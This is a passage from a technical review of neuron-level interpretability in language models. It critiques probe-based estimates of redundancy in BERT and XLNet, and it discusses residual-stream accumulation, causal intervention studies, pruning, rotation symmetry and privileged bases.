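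On the four word tasks at c = 0.8, BERT has between 748 and 764 clusters and XLNet between 762 and 775, all very close to 768, the number of coordinates in one layer. We would expect this if most clusters consisted of the same coordinate in all thirteen layers, so that coordinate 300 after layer 1 shares a cluster with coordinate 300 after layers 2, 3 and so on. Keeping one coordinate from each such cluster would remove 12/13 of the coordinates, or 92.3 percent, which is almost exactly the share removed on the word tasks.

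Clusters of this kind would form even if every layer added something entirely new. Suppose that the embedding layer, counted as layer 0, gives a coordinate its initial value, and that each of the twelve later layers adds an independent contribution with the same variance. After layer ℓ the coordinate is a sum of ℓ + 1 contributions, and its correlation with its own value after a later layer m is

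r = √((ℓ + 1) / (m + 1))

Between layers 6 and 12, this correlation is 0.73. The embedding value correlates least with the others, but its average correlation with the twelve later values is still 0.41. That is a distance of 0.59, below the clustering threshold of c = 0.7, so all thirteen values would fall into one cluster. If different coordinates were uncorrelated, there would be exactly 768 clusters, and 92 percent of the network would count as redundant. Yet the thirteen values contain thirteen independent contributions, so nobody could work out the other twelve values from the one that is kept.

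The example leaves out BERT's normalisation, which makes older contributions fade faster. Real layers also add contributions of different sizes. The example still shows that a high percentage at c = 0.7 is weak evidence that layers repeat each other's information.

Dalvi and colleagues suggested instead that narrowing the layers would compress a model better than removing whole layers, because at c = 0.3 about 95 percent of the clusters stayed within one layer or a few neighbouring ones. But the result would be the same if clusters followed one coordinate through neighbouring layers. BERT's 2,566 clusters at this threshold, about three per coordinate, are consistent with that. If most clusters are of this kind, the similarity is mainly between layers, and the coordinates within a layer are much less alike.

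Scores on the sentence tasks drop sharply at c = 0.9, even though about 800 coordinates remain. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT's score fell from 81.7 to 53.2 with 798 coordinates. The marker token is probably the cause. Its vector before the first layer is the same in every input, so its 768 embedding coordinates never vary and their correlations are undefined. The NeuroX code sets undefined correlations to zero, which puts these coordinates at the maximum distance from all others and leaves each in its own cluster. If the study used the same rule, only 30 of the 798 coordinates kept on MNLI could carry any information about the sentences. Consistent with this, no sentence task in either model ever has fewer than 778 clusters. The 768 constant coordinates would also be kept at c = 0.7, so the sentence tasks would need even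 fewer coordinates than the table suggests.

### How much does a layer inherit?

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) found direct evidence that BERT's layers pass on much of what they receive. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, they split the output of each attention block into a part that comes from other tokens and a part that comes from the token's own vector, mostly through the residual connection. Measured by vector length, the part from other tokens made up 18.8 percent on average in BERT-base, though it ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent for single tokens. Earlier analyses that looked only at attention weights had put the average at 97 percent. Kobayashi and colleagues did not measure the feed-forward blocks, which also change the vector, so a whole layer preserves less than these figures suggest.

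Newer models also carry individual coordinates forward. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B before every attention and feed-forward block. A typical coordinate's values at successive points correlated above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and more strongly later on. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that in the OPT models, a block's input has a much larger norm than the update the block adds. The input and output therefore point in nearly the same direction, even though the update is almost at right angles to the input. The first layer is an exception because its update is larger.

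Residual connections also keep the axes aligned across layers. Without them, a layer could rotate its representation without losing information, and coordinate 300 in one layer would then have no relation to coordinate 300 in the next. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) compared a simple feed-forward network with and without residual connections and concluded that the connections remove this ambiguity.

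Dalvi and colleagues compared entire layers too, using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per word and each column shifted to have mean zero. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated and rescaled version of the other. Neighbouring layers in BERT and XLNet were highly similar, except for the last two. Dalvi and colleagues speculated that the final layer is specialised for the training task, while lower layers hold more general information about language.

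Here again, adding things up is enough to create similarity. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, condensed the CKA values between all of a model's L layers into one number, which is L if the layers are orthogonal to one another and 1 if they are identical. For an idealised stream like the one in the example, where each layer adds an update unrelated to the others, they proved that this number is

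2L / (L + 1)

The idealised value stays below 2 however many layers there are. For a 12-layer stream it is 1.85, even though none of the layers repeats another's work. Gahtan and colleagues then measured sixteen next-token prediction models with 6 to 64 layers. Fifteen scored 20 to 44 percent below the idealised value, largely because the updates of different layers were correlated. Real layers therefore overlap more than accumulation alone requires, but Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking a low value as a sign that a model leaves its layers unused. They did not test BERT or XLNet.

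### The smallest set for each task

To measure task-specific redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the coordinates of all layers by probe weight, a method called linguistic correlation analysis. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked coordinates that kept a new probe's score within about 3 percent of the full probe's.

| Task | BERT: coordinates needed | BERT: score with all → with the set | XLNet: coordinates needed |
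|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 290 | 95.7 → 94.3 | 280 |
| Semantic tags | 330 | 92.2 → 90.8 | 290 |
| Chunking | 750 | 94.4 → 93.8 | 660 |
| CCG supertags | 330 | 89.9 → 88.7 | 690 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 30 | 90.6 → 88.4 | 70 |
| Same meaning? (MRPC) | 190 | 86.3 → 85.0 | 170 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 30 | 81.7 → 81.8 | 90 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 40 | 90.3 → 89.1 | 20 |
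| Same question? (QQP) | 10 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 20 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 320 | 69.7 → 68.6 | 400 |
| Degree of similarity (STS-B) | 290 | 89.6 → 88.3 | 300 |

The largest set, 750 coordinates for chunking in BERT, is 7.5 percent of the network, which is where the figure of "at least 92 percent" comes from. That figure applies to only one task at a time. The four word tasks all used the same pretrained BERT. If their sets did not overlap, a probe for all four would need 1,700 coordinates, or 17 percent of the network.

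These counts also bear on whether syntax needs more neurons than part of speech. When Durrani and colleagues tuned the penalties separately for each task, CCG in BERT needed almost four times as many neurons as part of speech at the stricter margin. When Dalvi and colleagues set both penalties to 0.00001 for every task, the difference nearly disappeared in BERT (330 neurons for CCG and 290 for part of speech) but remained in XLNet (690 and 280). The studies also used different margins, so the penalties may not fully explain the change, but the BERT results are no longer good evidence that complex syntax is more distributed than part of speech.

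Fine-tuning may explain why such small sets of neurons are enough for sentence tasks. It trains the network to make the answer available to a simple classifier that reads the marker token's final vector, and for a yes-or-no question, one direction in that vector is enough. Fine-tuning may well have gathered the answer into a few coordinates of the upper layers, or copied it into so many that any few of them suffice. Dalvi and colleagues similarly suggest that the network moulds its features into a few high-level ones for the sentence. But they ran the sentence tasks only on fine-tuned models, so their results can't show how many coordinates the pretrained BERT would have needed to tell whether two questions match.

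Single-layer scores fit this account. On QQP, BERT's embedding layer scores 63.2, layer 6 scores 85.8 and layer 12 scores 91.1. Word-level tasks peak in much earlier layers, and on part-of-speech tagging, eleven of the thirteen layers score within 1 percent of the full probe. On RTE, no single BERT layer comes that close. However, RTE has only 277 test examples, so its drop from 69.7 to 68.6 in the table is a difference of three sentence pairs.

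### Where the savings come from

Dalvi and colleagues used their findings to design a procedure for building classifiers that need less compute. It first finds the lowest layer whose probe performs within 1 percent of the full probe, and discards all higher layers. It then clusters the remaining coordinates and keeps one per cluster. Finally, it ranks these by probe weight and keeps the smallest set that performs well enough.

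For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, choosing a layer reduced the coordinates from 9,984 to 2,304, and clustering and ranking reduced them further to 300. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 93.9 percent. Across the four word tasks, the procedure kept an average of 425 coordinates in BERT and 400 in XLNet, and accuracy fell by about one point. For the sentence tasks, it kept only 90 in BERT and 150 in XLNet. Some tasks lost more accuracy than the average. In BERT, sentiment and RTE each dropped by 3.6 points.

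Nearly all the time saved in running the models comes from skipping layers. On word tasks, BERT ran 2.8 times as fast and XLNet 6.2 times. On sentence tasks, where BERT needed almost all its layers, it ran just 10 percent faster. Using fewer coordinates speeds up the classifier, whose training time fell from 50 to 10 seconds in one test, but it doesn't make the transformer narrower. BERT still has to compute all 768 coordinates in every layer up to the selected one to produce the 300 used for part of speech.

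The study did not remove anything from the running network below that layer, so it does not show whether BERT itself could work without the discarded coordinates. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports one test on a running model. Six MLP neurons help that model put "an" before a vowel, and removing any one of them had little effect.

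### Would a random set do as well?

Showing that the clustering finds redundant coordinates requires comparing the ones it keeps with equally many chosen at random. Dalvi and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their results for single layers are a rough substitute. One layer has 768 coordinates, about as many as the clustering keeps on the word tasks at c = 0.7. In BERT, layer 6 alone scored 96.3 on part of speech and layer 7 alone scored 91.9 on CCG, against 96.2 and 91.6 for the coordinates kept by the clustering. The best single layer scored higher than the clustering on all four word tasks in both models. Choosing the best of thirteen layers after seeing the scores gives the layers a small advantage, but the clustering clearly isn't needed to find 768 good coordinates.

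Random sets of neurons do well in other studies, including Stańczak and colleagues' test on BERT's last layer. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) tested image models and noted that, unlike Dalvi and colleagues, it drew neurons at random and from one layer instead of all of them. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, a random fifth of the second-to-last layer was enough for a new probe to come within 5 percent of the full layer's accuracy at sorting pictures into ten classes. In a small vision transformer with 384 coordinates, a random 30 percent kept nine tenths of the accuracy on the same task, while a task with 100 classes needed half the layer.

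*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2025) reports similar results for six models that turn a whole text into one vector. Removing a random half of the coordinates lowered performance by less than 10 percent over 26 classification and retrieval tasks, and correlations between coordinates did not explain why. So a probe can do without many coordinates even within a single layer, where the residual stream can't supply copies from other depths. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) found that classification tolerated shortened vectors best and retrieval much less well. This makes sense, since a classifier needs only the few directions that separate its classes, whereas retrieval depends on fine differences in distance between many texts.

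### Models of code and models with fewer bits

In *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) applied the whole procedure to BERT, RoBERTa and five models trained on program code, each with 9,984 coordinates. They reported that more than 95 percent of the coordinates were redundant for four programming tasks. In their detailed results, the combined procedure removed between 94.0 and 99.9 percent.

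Most of this reduction depends on knowing the task. Clustering alone, with a threshold chosen for each model and task, removed between 0 and 98.8 percent of the coordinates. Both extremes occurred on the same task, labeling pieces of Java code as keywords, numbers, text strings and so on. Sharma and colleagues found no threshold worth using for GraphCodeBERT, but for BERT they kept only 116 coordinates and accuracy rose from 74.6 to 83.8 percent. The rise again suggests that the full probe was a weak baseline.

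The full probes were even weaker on two of the other tasks, scoring between 48 and 67 percent at detecting defective code and between 47 and 54 percent at matching code to search queries. Both tasks have two possible answers, so some of these probes did no better than guessing. RoBERTa's score on defects even rose from 48.4 to 57.0 percent with only nine coordinates. If a probe has learned almost nothing, one can remove most of its inputs without loss, so we learn little about the model from such a result. Detecting duplicated code is a better test. CodeBERT's F1 score on this task, which combines precision and recall, was 0.805 with all coordinates and 0.799 with nine. But Sharma and colleagues had fine-tuned the model for the task, which probably explains why so few coordinates were enough, as with BERT's ten for matching questions.

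Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) thought these coarser weights might make more neurons carry identical information. To test this in Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, they counted pairs of neurons within a layer whose activations correlated at 0.8 or more while the models answered yes-or-no questions.

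| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 907,352 pairs | 748,867 | 781,583 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21,644 pairs | 24,124 | 23,315 |

Quantization reduced the number of strongly correlated neuron pairs in Phi-2 by 14 to 17 percent and raised it in Llama by 8 to 11 percent, so it had no consistent effect. These pairs are a small share of all possible pairs. The three Llama layers that Singh and Sajjad examined have 11,008 neurons each, which gives about 180 million possible pairs within layers, and roughly one in 8,000 of them was strongly correlated.

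These are MLP neurons, though, which don't carry values over from the layer below. The test also compared neurons only within a layer and required a correlation of 0.8, whereas Dalvi and colleagues' clusters could form at an average correlation of 0.3. A low count in Llama is therefore compatible with 85 percent redundancy among BERT's output coordinates. Phi-2's higher count may be partly an artefact, because correlation ignores scale. About 21 percent of the neurons in its first layer stayed between −0.1 and 0.1, and two neurons that are almost inactive can still count as a redundant pair.

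## Does the model use the neurons that probes select?

Most of the redundancy results so far come from probes. They show how many coordinates a separate classifier can do without, but the model itself may use other coordinates, or not use the property at all. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its first hidden unit holds i + j, its second i + j + k and its third k, and the output copies the second. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first unit, but setting that unit to zero leaves the output at 9.

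Trained models behave in the same way. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties even from models that could not use those properties for their task. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), researchers removed the information that probes had found, checked the model's predictions, and found that a high probe score did not mean the model used the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that a probe may pick up leftovers from earlier processing.

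An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model doesn't use syntactic information when it does. If the model holds two copies of that information, a probe may learn to use one while the model uses the other, and changing the probe's copy then has no effect on the model's output. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) describes this case and reports similar effects in trained models.

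### A good ranking or a good probe?

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) applies this objection to single neurons and adds another. Researchers usually test a ranking of neurons by giving the top-ranked ones to a probe, often the same kind of probe that produced the ranking. A good probe could then score high even if the ranking is poor.

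They compared three rankings. The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe, much like linguistic correlation analysis. The Gaussian ranking uses Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' greedy selection. The third, which they introduced and called Probeless, needs no probe. It gives each coordinate the score

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the coordinate's average over all words with the value z, such as past tense, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. A coordinate that averages 0.2 on present-tense verbs and 0.5 on past-tense verbs scores 0.3 for tense.

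The main experiments used multilingual BERT and covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 attributes and layers 2, 7 and 12. Antverg and Belinkov gave both the linear and the Gaussian probe the top neurons from every ranking, from every ranking reversed, and from a random order.

In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own best ones, and sometimes it was the other way round. The Gaussian probe was also less selective (better at memorising arbitrary labels for words), which inflates its accuracy without improving its ranking.

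The rankings still had some value, since each probe did significantly better with top-ranked neurons than with random ones in like-for-like comparisons. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few neurons, but better with its own when it used many.

### Changing neurons inside BERT

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed coordinates in one layer, let the remaining layers run, and looked at the word the model predicted. They did this for English, Spanish and French.

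In most cases, the researchers could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output, whichever ranking they followed. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words or stray punctuation rather than, for example, the same verb in another tense.

This test measures redundancy in the running model, and its result is well below the 85 percent that Dalvi and colleagues found with probes. The comparison is loose because the 85 percent figure covers all layers at once. The test was also easy, because the researchers did not mask any words and BERT only had to reproduce a word in its input.

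Shifting the coordinates towards another value of the attribute worked much better. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, Antverg and Belinkov added

αₖ (q(past) − q(present))

to each selected coordinate, with αₖ falling from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest-ranked. They then counted how often the model predicted the same word with a different value, such as "made" for "makes". The table gives this share for layer 12 of multilingual BERT at the point where changing more neurons hardly raised it, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

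| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |

Across three layers and eight language-attribute pairs, Probeless had the highest share in 19 of 24 cases, and the Gaussian ranking had the highest in none. Yet the Gaussian ranking had been the best for probing with few neurons, and Probeless had usually been behind the other two. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Probeless and the linear ranking did about equally well,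 and the Gaussian ranking was again the weakest.

However, the intervention gives Probeless an advantage. Probeless ranks coordinates by how much their averages differ between attribute values, and the intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to that difference. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking can produce a larger total shift. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar problem in probing, where the ranking and the test came from the same method. The linear ranking may share some of the advantage, since its top neurons usually overlapped with those of Probeless more than the Gaussian ranking's did.

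The shifts are also large. If the coordinate that averages 0.2 on present-tense verbs and 0.5 on past-tense ones ranked first, it would move by 2.4, eight times the normal difference. So the experiment is good evidence that changing a few dozen coordinates can change a word's tense or gender in the output, but weaker evidence about which coordinates the model normally relies on.

A newer experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truthfulness in Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how strongly small changes to it affected the model's choice between "True" and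 "False" responses. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high on both lists, the model's answer flipped on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and removing as many random features flipped 1 percent. The gap between the first two groups was smaller when they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, with 12.2 percent flipped for features high on both lists and 8.5 percent for those high only on the probe's. The features that ranked high only on the probe's list therefore had some effect on the model, but a high probe weight was a poor guide to the size of that effect.

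### How far do ranking methods agree?

If several methods picked the same neurons, that would at least show which neurons carry the most information. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. They were the Gaussian ranking, three linear probes (with the λ₁ penalty, the λ₂ penalty or both), Probeless, and IoU, which measures how well a neuron's high activations coincide with the words that have a given label.

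They used two scores based on voting. AvgOverlap compares a method's top neurons with those of each other method by

|S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either, and then averages the results. NeuronVote takes order into account. Each method gives more points to the neurons it ranks higher, the points add up to a joint ranking, and a method's score is its overlap with the top of that ranking. The table shows the scores for part of speech in BERT, averaged over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12.

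| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear probe, both penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Linear probe, λ₁ only | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Linear probe, λ₂ only | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

An overlap of 0.269 means that two lists of 50 neurons share about 21, so even the method that agreed best with the others typically shared less than half of its neurons with them. Only the closest pairs reach the overlap of more than 60 percent that Fan and colleagues emphasise for the best methods. Probeless overlapped by up to 66 percent with the linear probe that uses both penalties, but by at most 30 percent with IoU, even though Probeless and IoU both work directly from activations.

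Methods can also agree for the wrong reason. Two of the top three are the same regression with slightly different penalties, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a bloc of similar methods could skew the vote. None of the six methods measures what the model does with a neuron, so they could all select the same neurons even if the model doesn't use them.

A list of salient neurons thus depends partly on the method used to produce it. Fan and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop linguistic correlation analysis, accept that different sets of neurons can capture the same concept and that no single set is correct. In their test, a probe that had to distinguish words with a given part of speech from other words reached 92 percent accuracy with 100 random neurons from a layer of BERT, and 95 to 98 percent with the neurons chosen by four of the methods.

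### Removing neurons from running models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, removed neurons from the model itself. They worked with four versions of Qwen2.5, two for mathematics and two for code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The neurons were MLP neurons, not output coordinates. Siam and colleagues recorded each neuron's average absolute activation on 800 prompts from the target task and on prompts from two other tasks, answering questions about a passage and everyday conversation. They then computed the score

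S = (mean on target task − mean on other tasks) / standard deviation

and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, the same share in every layer, together with their weights. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems or programming tasks that each model then solved, without any retraining.

| MLP neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
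| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 30% | 68.7 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 19.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

The larger models kept half or more of their accuracy after losing 35 percent of these neurons, but the small code model kept only about a tenth. Accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage, because with 30 percent removed, the larger mathematics model got stuck repeating itself in 99.7 percent of its answers, often after giving the right solution. Removing random neurons did more harm than removing the lowest-scoring ones at every level.

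When Siam and colleagues removed the highest-scoring neurons instead, the models nearly failed at 5 percent and lost all accuracy on the target task at about 10 percent, which is still about 54,000 neurons in the 7B models. Performance on the other tasks fell much less, which suggests that the removed neurons were fairly specific to mathematics or code. But on those other tasks, Siam and colleagues only measured how similar in meaning the answers were to the original model's, which can be an easier test to pass than solving a mathematics problem with one correct result.

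The score for ranking neurons resembles Probeless, since both compare average activations. Simple statistics like these can therefore find neurons that a model needs, at least in large groups. They also miss some, because a neuron with an average activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 elsewhere can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is much more active on mathematics. Siam and colleagues think this is partly why accuracy falls steeply beyond 15 to 20 percent.

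The answer depends largely on how specialised neurons are defined. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) found that disturbing the neurons whose activations best predicted a task's labels hurt the model much more than disturbing random ones, but that neurons chosen by an older selectivity index mattered no more than random ones. A trained network may also depend on specialised neurons that it didn't need to develop. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that penalised networks during training for having neurons selective for one class. The networks worked about as well without such neurons, and sometimes better.

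### Replies from the probing authors

Durrani and colleagues partly addressed the objection with control tasks, which are evidence that the selected neurons carry linguistic information. But neither these tasks nor the group's ablation of the probe's inputs involves the model's own predictions.

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons from running translation models. They accepted that neurons selected for an auxiliary task like tagging may not be the most important ones for translation. Their later survey, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, says that probing does not inherently show how much a neuron matters to the model's performance.

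The earlier findings therefore still show which information is present and roughly how concentrated it is. But the 400 neurons selected for part of speech in BERT may not be the ones it uses to process parts of speech, and BERT still needs the 85 percent of neurons that a probe can do without.

Members of the same group also produced the best early evidence that a model can use a neuron chosen for its predictive value. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied LSTMs that translated from English. For each neuron in the encoder, they fitted a small classifier to predict a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then changed the most predictive neuron's value at the source word and let the model translate.

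Changing one neuron turned past tense into present in 67 percent of cases and present into past in 49 percent. At the best setting, translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points. Number and gender were harder to control. Changing five neurons for each property succeeded in 37 percent of cases for number and 21 percent for gender, and changing more neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues suspected that these properties were more distributed than tense.

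They also searched other networks for counterparts of a tense neuron from an English–Arabic model. The best matches in two other English–Arabic models correlated with it at 0.66 and 0.57. In three models that only learned to copy English sentences, the correlations were 0.33, 0.19 and 0.03 in absolute value. So the neuron seems to develop because translation requires it.

An LSTM neuron's output always lies between −1 and 1, but Bau and colleagues had to set one neuron to −20 to get the present tense in a French example. In a Spanish example, setting a neuron to 0.125 was enough to turn "las partes interesadas" (the interested parties) into the singular "la parte interesada". Because 0.125 is within the neuron's normal range, this result is better evidence that the model uses the neuron for number in ordinary translation.

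## Do single coordinates of a layer's output mean anything?

Each LSTM neuron that Bau and colleagues changed has its own nonlinearity, but BERT's output coordinates do not. Each coordinate is one of 768 numbers that locate a point, and their values depend on the direction of the axes. If the axes are arbitrary, a result like "35 coordinates are enough" describes the axes as much as the model. Comparing it with later results on MLP neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary, would also be unfair.

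### Turning the axes

A block never reads the coordinates of the residual stream one by one. It multiplies the whole vector by a matrix. Suppose we rotate every vector x in the stream to xR, where R is a rotation matrix, so that RRᵀ = I. To compensate, we replace W₁ in the feed-forward block with RᵀW₁, W₂ with W₂R and b₂ with b₂R. The block then computes

max(0, xR·RᵀW₁ + b₁)W₂R + b₂R = FFN(x)R

which is its old output, rotated. We can treat the attention blocks, the embeddings and the final prediction step in the same way. Leaving normalisation aside, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, but its coordinate 300 is now a mixture of all 768 old coordinates.

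Two dimensions are enough to see what this does to a focused property. Let n be 1 on nouns and 0 on other words, and let s be 1 on words that open a sentence and 0 elsewhere. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (n, s) into

u = (n − s)/√2, v = (n + s)/√2

| Word | n, s | u, v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Noun | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Sentence opener | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

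Before the rotation, a probe can identify nouns from the first coordinate alone. Afterwards, u is 0 both for nouns that open a sentence and for words that are neither nouns nor openers, while v is 0.71 both for nouns that don't open a sentence and for openers that aren't nouns. The probe therefore needs both coordinates, from which it recovers n exactly as (u + v)/√2. The rotation has changed nouns from focused to distributed without changing the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rotation to show that a neuron can respond to two features even when their directions are at right angles.

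MLP neurons are different because the max in the formula acts on each of them separately. The max turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), which the 45-degree rotation then turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which the max leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, no adjustment of the surrounding matrices can undo an arbitrary rotation of the MLP neurons.

Rotating the stream leaves some of the earlier findings unchanged. The accuracy of an unpenalised linear probe on a whole layer stays the same, as does the CKA similarity between two layers. The λ₂ penalty also stays the same, because a rotation preserves the length of the weight vector. But the λ₁ penalty, the ranking of neurons, the size of a minimal set and the correlations between coordinates all depend on the axes.

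### Why real axes are special

Layer normalisation already breaks the symmetry in BERT. For coordinate j it computes

yⱼ = γⱼ(xⱼ − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + βⱼ

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance over the vector's coordinates, ε is a small constant, and γⱼ and βⱼ are a learned scale and shift for that coordinate alone. In models that normalise only a copy of the stream, the next matrix can absorb γ. BERT normalises the stream itself, so a rotated BERT would need a full matrix in place of 768 separate scales. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) likewise lists per-coordinate scales among the parts of a transformer that prevent the weights from absorbing a rotation.

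Training matters more, at least in the 200-million-parameter language model that researchers at Anthropic studied for *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would point in a random direction, and the numbers in an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution. The researchers tested this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's activations, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

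They then tested possible causes of the extreme values. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which counted against rounding errors as the cause. Finally, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every block. It performed as well as the original, and its extreme values appeared along the axes that the blocks computed in, while the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. So the model doesn't need special axes, but something in training creates them.

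The remaining possible cause was Adam, the optimiser used to train both this model and BERT. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its step doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient is steadily (1, 0), Adam's step is roughly (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), but Adam's step is roughly (1, 1), which is 1.4 times as long.

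The Anthropic team did not test Adam directly. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Kurtosis minus 3 rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis, though it comes from one small model.

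A few extreme coordinates can produce high kurtosis even if most coordinates carry no meaning on their own. In a 768-number vector of pure noise, making one coordinate twenty times the typical size of the others raises kurtosis from 3 to about 90. These results could therefore come from a few extreme coordinates, while nouns and verbs still lie in arbitrary directions.

A coordinate's content also changes from one training run to the next. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random starts. Their streams seemed to differ by a uniformly random rotation. The rotation's distance from no rotation matched the value expected by chance to within 0.1 percent, and its eigenvalues also looked random. But randomly reshuffling the coordinates would give nearly the same distance and spread of eigenvalues. These measurements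 therefore show that coordinate 300 has no fixed role across runs, but it could still have a definite role within each run.

### Outlier dimensions

A few coordinates in BERT clearly have a role. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose scale γ and shift β were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two such outlier dimensions, 308 and 381. To disable one, they set its γ and β to zero in all twelve layers, which changes 24 of the model's 110 million parameters.

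The table gives the loss at predicting masked words. For comparison, the researchers disabled equally many randomly chosen coordinates.

| Model | Outliers | Loss, intact | Loss, random coordinates disabled | Loss, outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

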